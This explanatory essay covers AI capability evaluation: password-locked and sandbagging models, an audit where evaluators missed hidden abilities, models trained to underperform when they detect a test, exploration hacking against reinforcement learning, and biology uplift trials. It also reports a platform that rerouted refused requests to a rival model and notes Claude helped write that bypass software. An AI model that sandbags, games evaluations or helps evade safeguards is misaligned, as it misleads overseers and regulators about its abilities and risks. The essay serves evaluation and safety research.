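Anthropic ran part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, on two versions of Claude. Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between the two evaluators' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic said that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable, so some of the difference may come from the set-up. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation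 was worse than METR's.

Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. Both figures can be correct, but the higher one is more relevant to a user who can run a task repeatedly and recognise the best result.

Some evaluations had more mundane faults: the evaluators didn't give the model a tool it needed, or the model stopped too early or put its answer in the wrong format. Real users can fix such problems in an afternoon, so a low score caused by them is very weak evidence that the risk is low.

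It is still unclear whether developers in general search more thoroughly now. In its 2026 tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic avoided many refusals by switching off classifiers or using a helpful-only version of the model, but a tester who removes every refusal can still use poor prompts.

### Models built to hide an ability

If an elicitation method gets nothing out of an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the method failed or there was nothing to find. Greenblatt and colleagues got round this by building "password-locked" models, which perform well only when a secret password appears in the prompt. The training data combine two kinds of example:

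{(x, weak answer)} and {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write good programs when it saw the password. Without the password, it learned to imitate a much weaker model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without using the password. Because they could measure the model in both states, they knew how large the elicitation gap was and how much of it each method closed:

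share of the gap recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 70% when unlocked and 60% after elicitation, the method has recovered 40 of the 50 points, or 80% of the gap.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from. Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked other kinds too, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords. Training on a subject that the lock didn't cover was much less effective.

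The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked model often stayed well below its real ability, no matter how many it trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which relied on fine-tuning with demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

If nobody can write good demonstrations, an evaluator can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. This often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes succeeded. In the maths experiment, the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely found a correct solution, so training had little to reinforce.

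These were small models from 2024, and Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect them against jailbreaks, so their experiments provide little evidence about prompting. Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, they found that prompting could bring out hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so on code generation, the hardest case. A third method, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, failed.

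*Reference-Grafting* partly overturns the conclusion about that third method. It sets one measurement of the model's internal activity to its value when the model performs honestly, instead of adding to the activity. This recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had built, but only 44% on a Gemma model. It also worked on three specialist coding models locked for the study, but was unreliable on a general reasoning model.

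This method needs a few examples of the model performing honestly. The obvious way to get them from a password-locked model is to use the password, but an evaluator who has the password doesn't need an elicitation method. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* makes the same point and doesn't use the password.

That study also complicates the rule that fine-tuning beats prompting. It tested four large models that the researchers had told to underperform, as well as password-locked and circuit-broken versions of a Mistral model. Circuit breaking is extra training that changes the model's internal activity when the password is missing, which should make the lock harder to remove. The researchers prompted the models by showing them five correctly answered questions or by supplying the first words of the reply. All the questions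 were multiple-choice.

| Model | How it hides the ability | Accuracy without elicitation | With the better prompting method | With the better form of ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | Instruction | 24% | 31% | 68% |
| Qwen3 32B | Instruction | 27% | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instruction | 47% | 51% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Instruction | 17% | 28% | 74% |
| Mistral base | Password | – | 58% | 39% |
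| Mistral instruct | Password | – | 51% | 21% |
| Mistral base | Password and circuit breaking | – | 61% | 58% |
| Mistral instruct | Password and circuit breaking | – | 28% | 34% |

On the models instructed to underperform, fine-tuning did better than prompting in three of four cases, by 11 to 47 points. On the two models with only a password, prompting did better by 19 and 30 points. A prompt that helps one model can harm another. Showing Mistral 24B correct answers reduced its accuracy from 24% to 16%.

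Too few demonstrations may explain some of the poor fine-tuning results. The models instructed to underperform were trained on only four demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. The results also varied a lot between runs. For Qwen3 32B, the five runs of full fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 19 points, so an evaluator who trained the model only once could easily have seen a failure where a second run would have succeeded. It makes more sense to try both methods, several times each, than to assume that fine-tuning always finds at least as much as prompting.

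### An audit that included honest models

The researchers in these experiments knew which models had hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested what happens when evaluators don't know. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless a password or trigger was present. A separate team had to identify the underperforming models.

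Of the two sandbagging models, Cedar imitated a much smaller model on almost every task, while Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar answered eight instead of eleven, with muddled reasoning like the smaller model's. The red team also trained odd habits into some of the models, such as using double negatives, to mislead the evaluators.

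The evaluators first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly and judged only Cedar fit for release. Prompting contributed most to the mistakes. Many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised the scores of honest models, and Cedar gained less from prompting than two of the honest models.

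They then had another 80 hours, when they could also train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct demonstration restored its full performance, and the evaluators identified it. They ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise, though a later analysis showed that one demonstration would have raised its score by about 35 points. They ended with two correct out of five.

Training the models not to refuse elicited no additional ability from either Cedar or Oak. This weakens the case for relying on a helpful-only version, although brief training of this kind isn't the same as a helpful-only model carefully built by a developer. Training on a different task worked for Cedar, which underperformed on almost every task, but it would not have exposed a model that underperformed only on selected tasks.

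Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. The study also had only one team of evaluators and ten models, five of them in a practice round, so it can't provide a reliable detection rate. It is better evidence that a capable team can test a sandbagging model in several ways and still recommend it for release.

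### When fine-tuning gives the wrong answer

Fine-tuning can also improve a model with no hidden ability. One honest model in the audit gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions after training on a single demonstration. Training raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, but the trigger that unlocked its hidden ability raised it by only 13, so most of the gain from training was not ability the red team had hidden.

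Noughts and crosses was the clearest case of teaching to the test. After seeing one winning game, most of the models, honest or not, scored close to 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by copying the winning moves.

A developer who only wants a cautious upper estimate can accept this kind of error. The error matters more to a regulator who wants to know whether a model deceived its evaluators, or to a company deciding whether a hosted model needs expensive safeguards. A partial solution is to give the same demonstrations to a model known to be honest and compare the gains. If the honest model gains 10 points and the suspected model gains 12, the demonstrations probably improved both. A gain of 50 points from one example is much harder to explain as learning.

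If training a model on one kind of problem also improves its performance on other kinds, that doesn't prove the model was sandbagging. Training that releases withheld abilities might produce such a broad improvement, while teaching a new skill might help only with similar problems. But in the audit, the honest reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems after training on a single programming example, as much as it gained from training on the reasoning problems directly.

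Fine-tuning can also miss an ability. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, and Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that models can learn to resist it by avoiding the attempts that training would reward. A failed run of reinforcement learning is therefore weaker evidence that an ability is absent than a failed run of training on good demonstrations, which the model doesn't choose.

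### When a model recognises the test

How much a failure should count depends on the method's miss rate, m: the chance that it finds nothing in a model that does have the ability. If a model without the ability always fails, then

odds that the model has the ability after a failed test = odds before × m

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and tests for it using a method with a 5% miss rate. If the test doesn't elicit the ability, the probability that the model has it is about 5%.

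Now suppose that one in ten models with the ability would recognise the test and underperform, and that the method misses 90% of those. The overall miss rate becomes

m = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.135

After a failed test, the probability that the model has the ability is about 12%. Trying more prompts of the same kind reduces only the first term of the sum, the misses among models that answer as well as they can. Even if the evaluator eliminated those misses, m would still be 0.09 and the probability about 8%.

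The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real share of models that would behave like this. Experiments show that the cue can be very slight. Oak underperformed when the description of its tools was indented by the usual four spaces and performed well when it was indented by two. An evaluator could try hundreds of differently worded prompts without changing the indentation.

*Reference-Grafting* describes a cue that is closer to recognising a test. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. They varied the wording of the cue during training, then tested the model with new wording. It answered 85% of the questions correctly without the cue and 4% with it, so it had learned to respond to the general idea of an evaluation rather than to a particular phrase.

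In both experiments, researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. For models without such training, Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that leading models can behave differently when evaluated and can imitate weaker systems. They also think basic monitoring would probably catch 2025 models that deliberately underperformed. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) argues that deliberate underperformance depends much more on the surrounding prompt than handwritten tests suggest.

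Evaluators can present the same task in two ways, once as a test and once as ordinary work. A large difference in scores would be a warning that failure on the test may not show that the ability is absent. Similar scores would be reassuring only if the ordinary version were convincing, which is difficult to establish.

Evaluators can also look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. In the audit, one such detector gave consistently high readings for Cedar, but the evaluators didn't trust it enough to act on them, partly because double negatives triggered it in other models. *Reference-Grafting* found that a detector built for one kind of sandbagging still worked on new sets of questions but not on models that had learned to sandbag in a different way. So when a detector finds nothing, the model may still be sandbagging in a way the detector can't pick up.

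### What official guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* mainly addresses weak searches. It recommends using prompts that break a task into steps, giving the model tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research suggesting that these techniques can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computation in training would.

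In its checklist, the institute asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test questions out of the material they use to develop their prompts, and fix obvious faults before drawing conclusions. They should share negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. It also wants evaluators to consider which techniques each kind of attacker could use, since running many copies of a model together takes more money and skill than writing a good prompt.

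These precautions make sense for a model that performs as well as it can, but they help less with a model like Cedar, which gained little from prompting.

Appendix 3.2 of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires more than matching the abilities of likely misusers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the code must also use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and suit the way people will use the model. Evaluators might change how much computation a model can use on a task, raise its usage limits or add tools.

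The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared these requirements with the practice of eight developers. It found some examples of flexible computation limits in cybersecurity tests, and of results that allowed five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both are better than a single attempt under tight limits, but a developer can report them and still have used poor prompts.

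The code also says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access without defining what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they receive | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read answers, possibly with a helpful-only version or with classifiers off | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
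| AL2 | Also fine-tune it on their own data and see some of its internal activity | Substantial | Significant increases in ability |
| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal activity and design their own training methods | Comprehensive | Very large increases in ability, or when release depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues think these levels correspond to the code's terms: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes. If so, a developer could follow best practice and still give outsiders no way to fine-tune the model. Outsiders could test whether a failure came from weak prompts or, with a helpful-only version, from refusals, but they couldn't run the one-demonstration training that exposed Cedar.

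Time also limits what evaluators can elicit. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators who have three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The team auditing Cedar and Oak ran out of time before training Oak on the one task that mattered, even though they had prepared many of their methods in advance.

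Giving outside evaluators more access creates risks for developers. An evaluator's notes on how to get past a classifier would help an attacker, and detailed outputs can reveal commercial secrets about a model's design. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the parameters on the company's servers and letting evaluators run approved operations remotely through temporary, logged accounts. This takes staff time, but it would let evaluators fine-tune a model without being able to copy it.

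### What would justify "the model cannot do this"

A claim that a model lacks an ability has to specify the conditions it covers. "The model can't hack" is too vague to test, but evaluators can investigate the claim that nobody with a month, ordinary tools and no access to the parameters could get the model to complete a particular intrusion exercise. If customers can fine-tune the model, the claim has to cover fine-tuning as well.

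The developer should also say in advance what result would prove its conclusion wrong. Stein-Perlman criticises OpenAI for leaving this out of its report on o3, a 2025 model. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded, without explaining why, that the model was below the company's high-risk threshold. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but outsiders couldn't judge them.

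The evidence should then address each of the other explanations for failure. To address a weak search, evaluators can show that skilled people made several attempts with varied approaches and suitable tools, and found and fixed simple faults. For suppression, they need to test a helpful-only version of the model and report how often it still refuses the tasks. For sandbagging, they need repeated fine-tuning runs on good demonstrations of the same kind of task, with an honest model trained the same way for comparison. At least some of the tests should look like ordinary use.

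Evaluators should also measure how often their methods miss a hidden ability. A developer could lock a harmless ability of similar difficulty behind a password in some copies of the model, mix these with unaltered copies, and ask the evaluators to identify the locked ones. If they found the ability in all of 20 locked copies, their true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Starting from even odds that the model has the dangerous ability, a failure to find it would then leave up to a 12% chance that the model has it. Real sandbagging might be harder to detect than a password lock, so the chance could be higher.

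Before testing begins, other evidence can lower the odds that the model has the ability. If the developer kept the relevant material out of the training data, and the model fails at simple parts of the task even after fine-tuning, it probably cannot do the whole task. A model that does well on every part but fails at the whole needs much closer examination, because its evaluators may just have given it poor tools for combining the parts.

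Abilities beyond those of human experts are the hardest to rule out. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable for these, because nobody can write good demonstrations. Evaluators would have to use reinforcement learning, which fails if the model never makes a successful attempt, either because it can't or because it deliberately avoids succeeding. A developer can truthfully report that its evaluators found no sign of such an ability by a certain date with certain methods, but it doesn't yet have good grounds for saying that the model lacks the ability.

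## Does the elicited text help anyone do harm?

Even if a model has a dangerous ability and a user gets at it, the user may be no more likely to succeed. Researchers report uplift either as the difference between the success rates with and without the model or as a ratio:

ratio = P(success with the model) / P(success without it)

In an invented example, a jailbroken model gives 100 novices a complete and accurate laboratory procedure that its policy restricts. Another 100 novices find the same procedure in an old textbook within an afternoon. In each group, eight people make it work and 92 fail because they contaminate their samples, a problem neither text covers. The difference between the two groups' success rates is zero and the ratio is 1, although a red team would have been right to record a successful jailbreak.

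A ratio can make a model's effect sound more alarming than it should. A model that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.4% quadruples it but adds only three successes per 1,000 attempts. Raising the rate from 20% to 35% multiplies it by only 1.75 but adds 150 successes per 1,000 attempts.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The nonprofit Active Site ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off.

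The volunteers worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus itself was harmless. The organisers gave them goals but no protocols. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA (cloning) and producing the virus. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

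| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The models therefore didn't raise the completion rate for the core sequence. They may have helped with growing cells, which the group with models managed about six days sooner. That group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, all except finishing the DNA assembly.

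Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given their statistical model and data, there is a 95% chance that the true effect lies between lowering success by about a quarter and more than doubling it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

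### What nine completions can show

Only nine volunteers completed the core sequence, so one person more or less changes the result a lot. If one more volunteer with models had finished and one fewer without them, the ratio of the two groups' completion rates would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's 6.6% is treated as exact, that interval corresponds to a completion rate between about 1.6% and 17% for people with models.

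Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair for the models tested, but the trial can't rule out an increase from 6.6% to 17%, which would be large if many people were trying to do harm.

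The result is much weaker evidence about models released in late 2026. The volunteers did most of their work with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only on 7 August, about two weeks before the study ended. The volunteers had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

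The set-up was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and the volunteers never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But they could work only during four-hour sessions and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, while an attacker could spend a year on the problem.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the low success rate is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys badly. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. If this is the main reason, better models might not help novices much.

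The models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to separate the two causes. To do this, their team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reviewed the volunteers' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. Before assembly, a volunteer had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which took only reading and reasoning.

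In the trial's records, 60 volunteers with access to models requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on work was 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) on the original count.

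If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted a model's mistakes may also have been better at laboratory work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. These improvements are a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but they don't measure it.

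In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, argue that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the volunteers without a model managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be difficult without a teacher. This suggests that novices are more capable than expected, but it also leaves less room for a model to help with that task.

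### Novices at a computer

Models helped much more in a study without laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants worked either with several mid-2025 models or with only the internet. Ten did the written tests, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds, did the longer computing tasks, usually one each.

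Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. Their figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts with only the internet scored 22.2%. But experts did better than the assisted novices on a test of molecular biology.

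On one long virology task, the group with models scored slightly lower than the group without them (53.4% against 58.2%). The organisers had given everyone the scientific paper that described the method, so nobody needed a model to find it. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the missing uplift, as the textbook does in the invented example. But the organisers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the task is not a reliable test.

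The assisted novices often did worse than the models alone. On the molecular biology test, they scored 25.3%, while the best model scored 49.2%. The novices would presumably have done better by copying the model's answers, but they couldn't reliably tell when to trust them. Better models may not help as much as their scores suggest unless users also learn when to defer to them.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. Their conclusion that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use is too strong, because participants may have had difficulties they didn't mention, and academic test questions may trigger fewer refusals than a real attacker's requests would.

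The two studies are compatible, because a model can help a novice choose the right answer on a test without helping them carry out weeks of experiments. The computer-based study is also small, especially for the written tests, where ten people each answered many questions. Its figures are evidence of a large effect on answering questions, but a poor basis for estimating how many more people could make a biological weapon.

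### Developers' judgements without safeguards

Developers have to judge newer models before anyone can run a trial of this length, and Marshall and colleagues summarise several of these judgements. Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but that it did not reach the company's threshold for helping experts with novel ones. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry, and Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

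The companies use different thresholds, so these results don't rank the models. The results are also decisions about precautions, based largely on tests and expert opinion, and saying that uplift can't be ruled out is a much weaker claim than saying it was measured.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic says its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It says it "cannot make that same assurance" about its current models.

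### Evidence from real misuse

The same report describes what people tried to do with Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud and weapons. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of what they did.

Its five biology cases involve very different kinds of help. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu, but the classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and planning. In another case, a customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block it because the research focused on weakening a virus. They also left the toxin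 work in the last two cases largely unblocked, because they are designed to keep novices away from known weapons and these users were scientists studying new compounds.

Writing a grant application in an hour probably saves a lot of time, but it doesn't show that the research will succeed or that the scientist couldn't have written the application unaided. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats uplifted by Claude.

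The hacking cases come closer to showing harm because there were victims. In one, criminals who had broken into a software company took about 34 hours to copy over 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic says that operations like those it describes would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is plausible, but it is Anthropic's estimate, because nobody can observe the same criminals working without AI. In the weapons section, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. Their field test apparently failed, and within hours they asked Claude why.

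Unlike a trial with paid volunteers, a developer's account can show that people with real projects seek this help, what they ask for, and how they respond to refusals. But the report has no control group, and Anthropic can't see what its users did offline or with other companies' models. The report also says the cases "aren't typical". A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

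Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic withheld the names of the biology institutions, the countries and the techniques. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The report doesn't go that far. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in appearing capable and responsible, and WDBO, a news outlet, noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Because of that interest, the details that make Anthropic look bad are easier to believe, such as the admission that Claude helped write software for getting round its own refusals.

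### When another model will answer

That software belonged to a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude. Its developer added a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. The developer later tested it with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

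This supports the argument that one model's refusals matter little when a more permissive model will answer. SecureBio's BioTIER test also supports it, since DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the test's 398 hazardous prompts. If an attacker can switch models, a strict developer denies help to legitimate users and prevents almost no harm. The platform's software switched models automatically, so its customers didn't need to know how.

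The argument assumes that the alternative is as good, and BioTIER measures whether a model answers, not how useful the answer is. What a refusal prevents can be written as

successes prevented = attempts × [P(success with the refusing model) − P(success with the best alternative)]

Suppose 5% of serious attempts would succeed with the internet alone, 6% with the best permissive model and 10% with the strongest model. If the strongest model refuses reliably, its refusals prevent four successes per 100 attempts. Once a permissive model is equally capable, those refusals prevent none, and attempts succeed twice as often as with the internet alone. Jailbreaking the strongest model has the same effect, since leading models keep most of their accuracy on short questions when jailbroken.

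In the bird flu case, by contrast, the researcher had to use much weaker models from the same company and, in Anthropic's judgement, got much less help as a result. Refusals can also expose a project. Anthropic began investigating the covert platform after a classifier blocked a grant application, and then warned other AI companies and governments. But no company can monitor users who move to a model running on their own computers.

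If every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others' permissive models as a reason not to refuse, and the strongest models would then all answer. Marshall and colleagues use the term "safeguard arbitrage" for moving between models to exploit their different rules, and they want developers to adopt a common minimum. A common minimum would help most with hosted models.

The case for refusing is therefore strongest for expert help that only the leading models can give, and weakest for facts that many models provide. A developer whose model refuses to give those facts needs another justification, such as slowing down people who give up easily.

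### A trial that could settle it

No published trial has measured these differences with late-2026 models. One could do so by randomly assigning people to four groups and having them work on harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones:

| Group | Resources |
|---|---|
| Internet | The internet, without language models |
| Permissive | The internet and the best freely available models |
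| Safeguarded | The same, plus a leading model as its developer sells it |
| Unsafeguarded | The same, plus that leading model without safeguards |

Comparing the permissive and internet groups would show how much uplift is already available to anyone. Comparing the unsafeguarded and permissive groups would show how much the leading model could add, and comparing the unsafeguarded and safeguarded groups would show how much of that its safeguards prevent. The safeguarded group would have to be allowed to try jailbreaks. The harmless stand-in tasks might not trigger the safeguards, so the developer would also need to adjust the safeguards to treat those tasks as restricted.

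Such a trial would have to be large. If 6.6% of people succeed without models, detecting a doubling to 13.2% with 80% power takes about 320 people per group in a standard two-sided test, or nearly 1,300 across four groups. Easier tasks or a longer trial would produce more completions, so fewer people would be needed. Counting intermediate steps would also reduce the number of people needed, but a person who gets further and still fails may be no more dangerous.

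METR (2026) published reflections by one of the organisers of the 2025 trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and METR considers skilled staff harder to find than money. Four leading models came out while the trial was running. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. If a trial found that a hosted model needed stronger safeguards, the company could still add them, but that wouldn't work for a model whose parameters are already public.

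Two new sources of funding could each support further trials. The Hewlett Foundation has given $3.4 million for research on how test scores relate to real laboratory ability, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If AI companies pay for the trials, the organisers should register their methods in advance and keep control of publication.

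A trial with novices would still leave out the scientists in Anthropic's cases. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is hard to define when the work is new, because there is no established protocol to compare it with. The closer their task comes to a real weapon, the more the trial itself becomes dangerous research. With experts, evaluators will probably have to rely on safer substitute tasks and records of real use, neither of which measures uplift directly.
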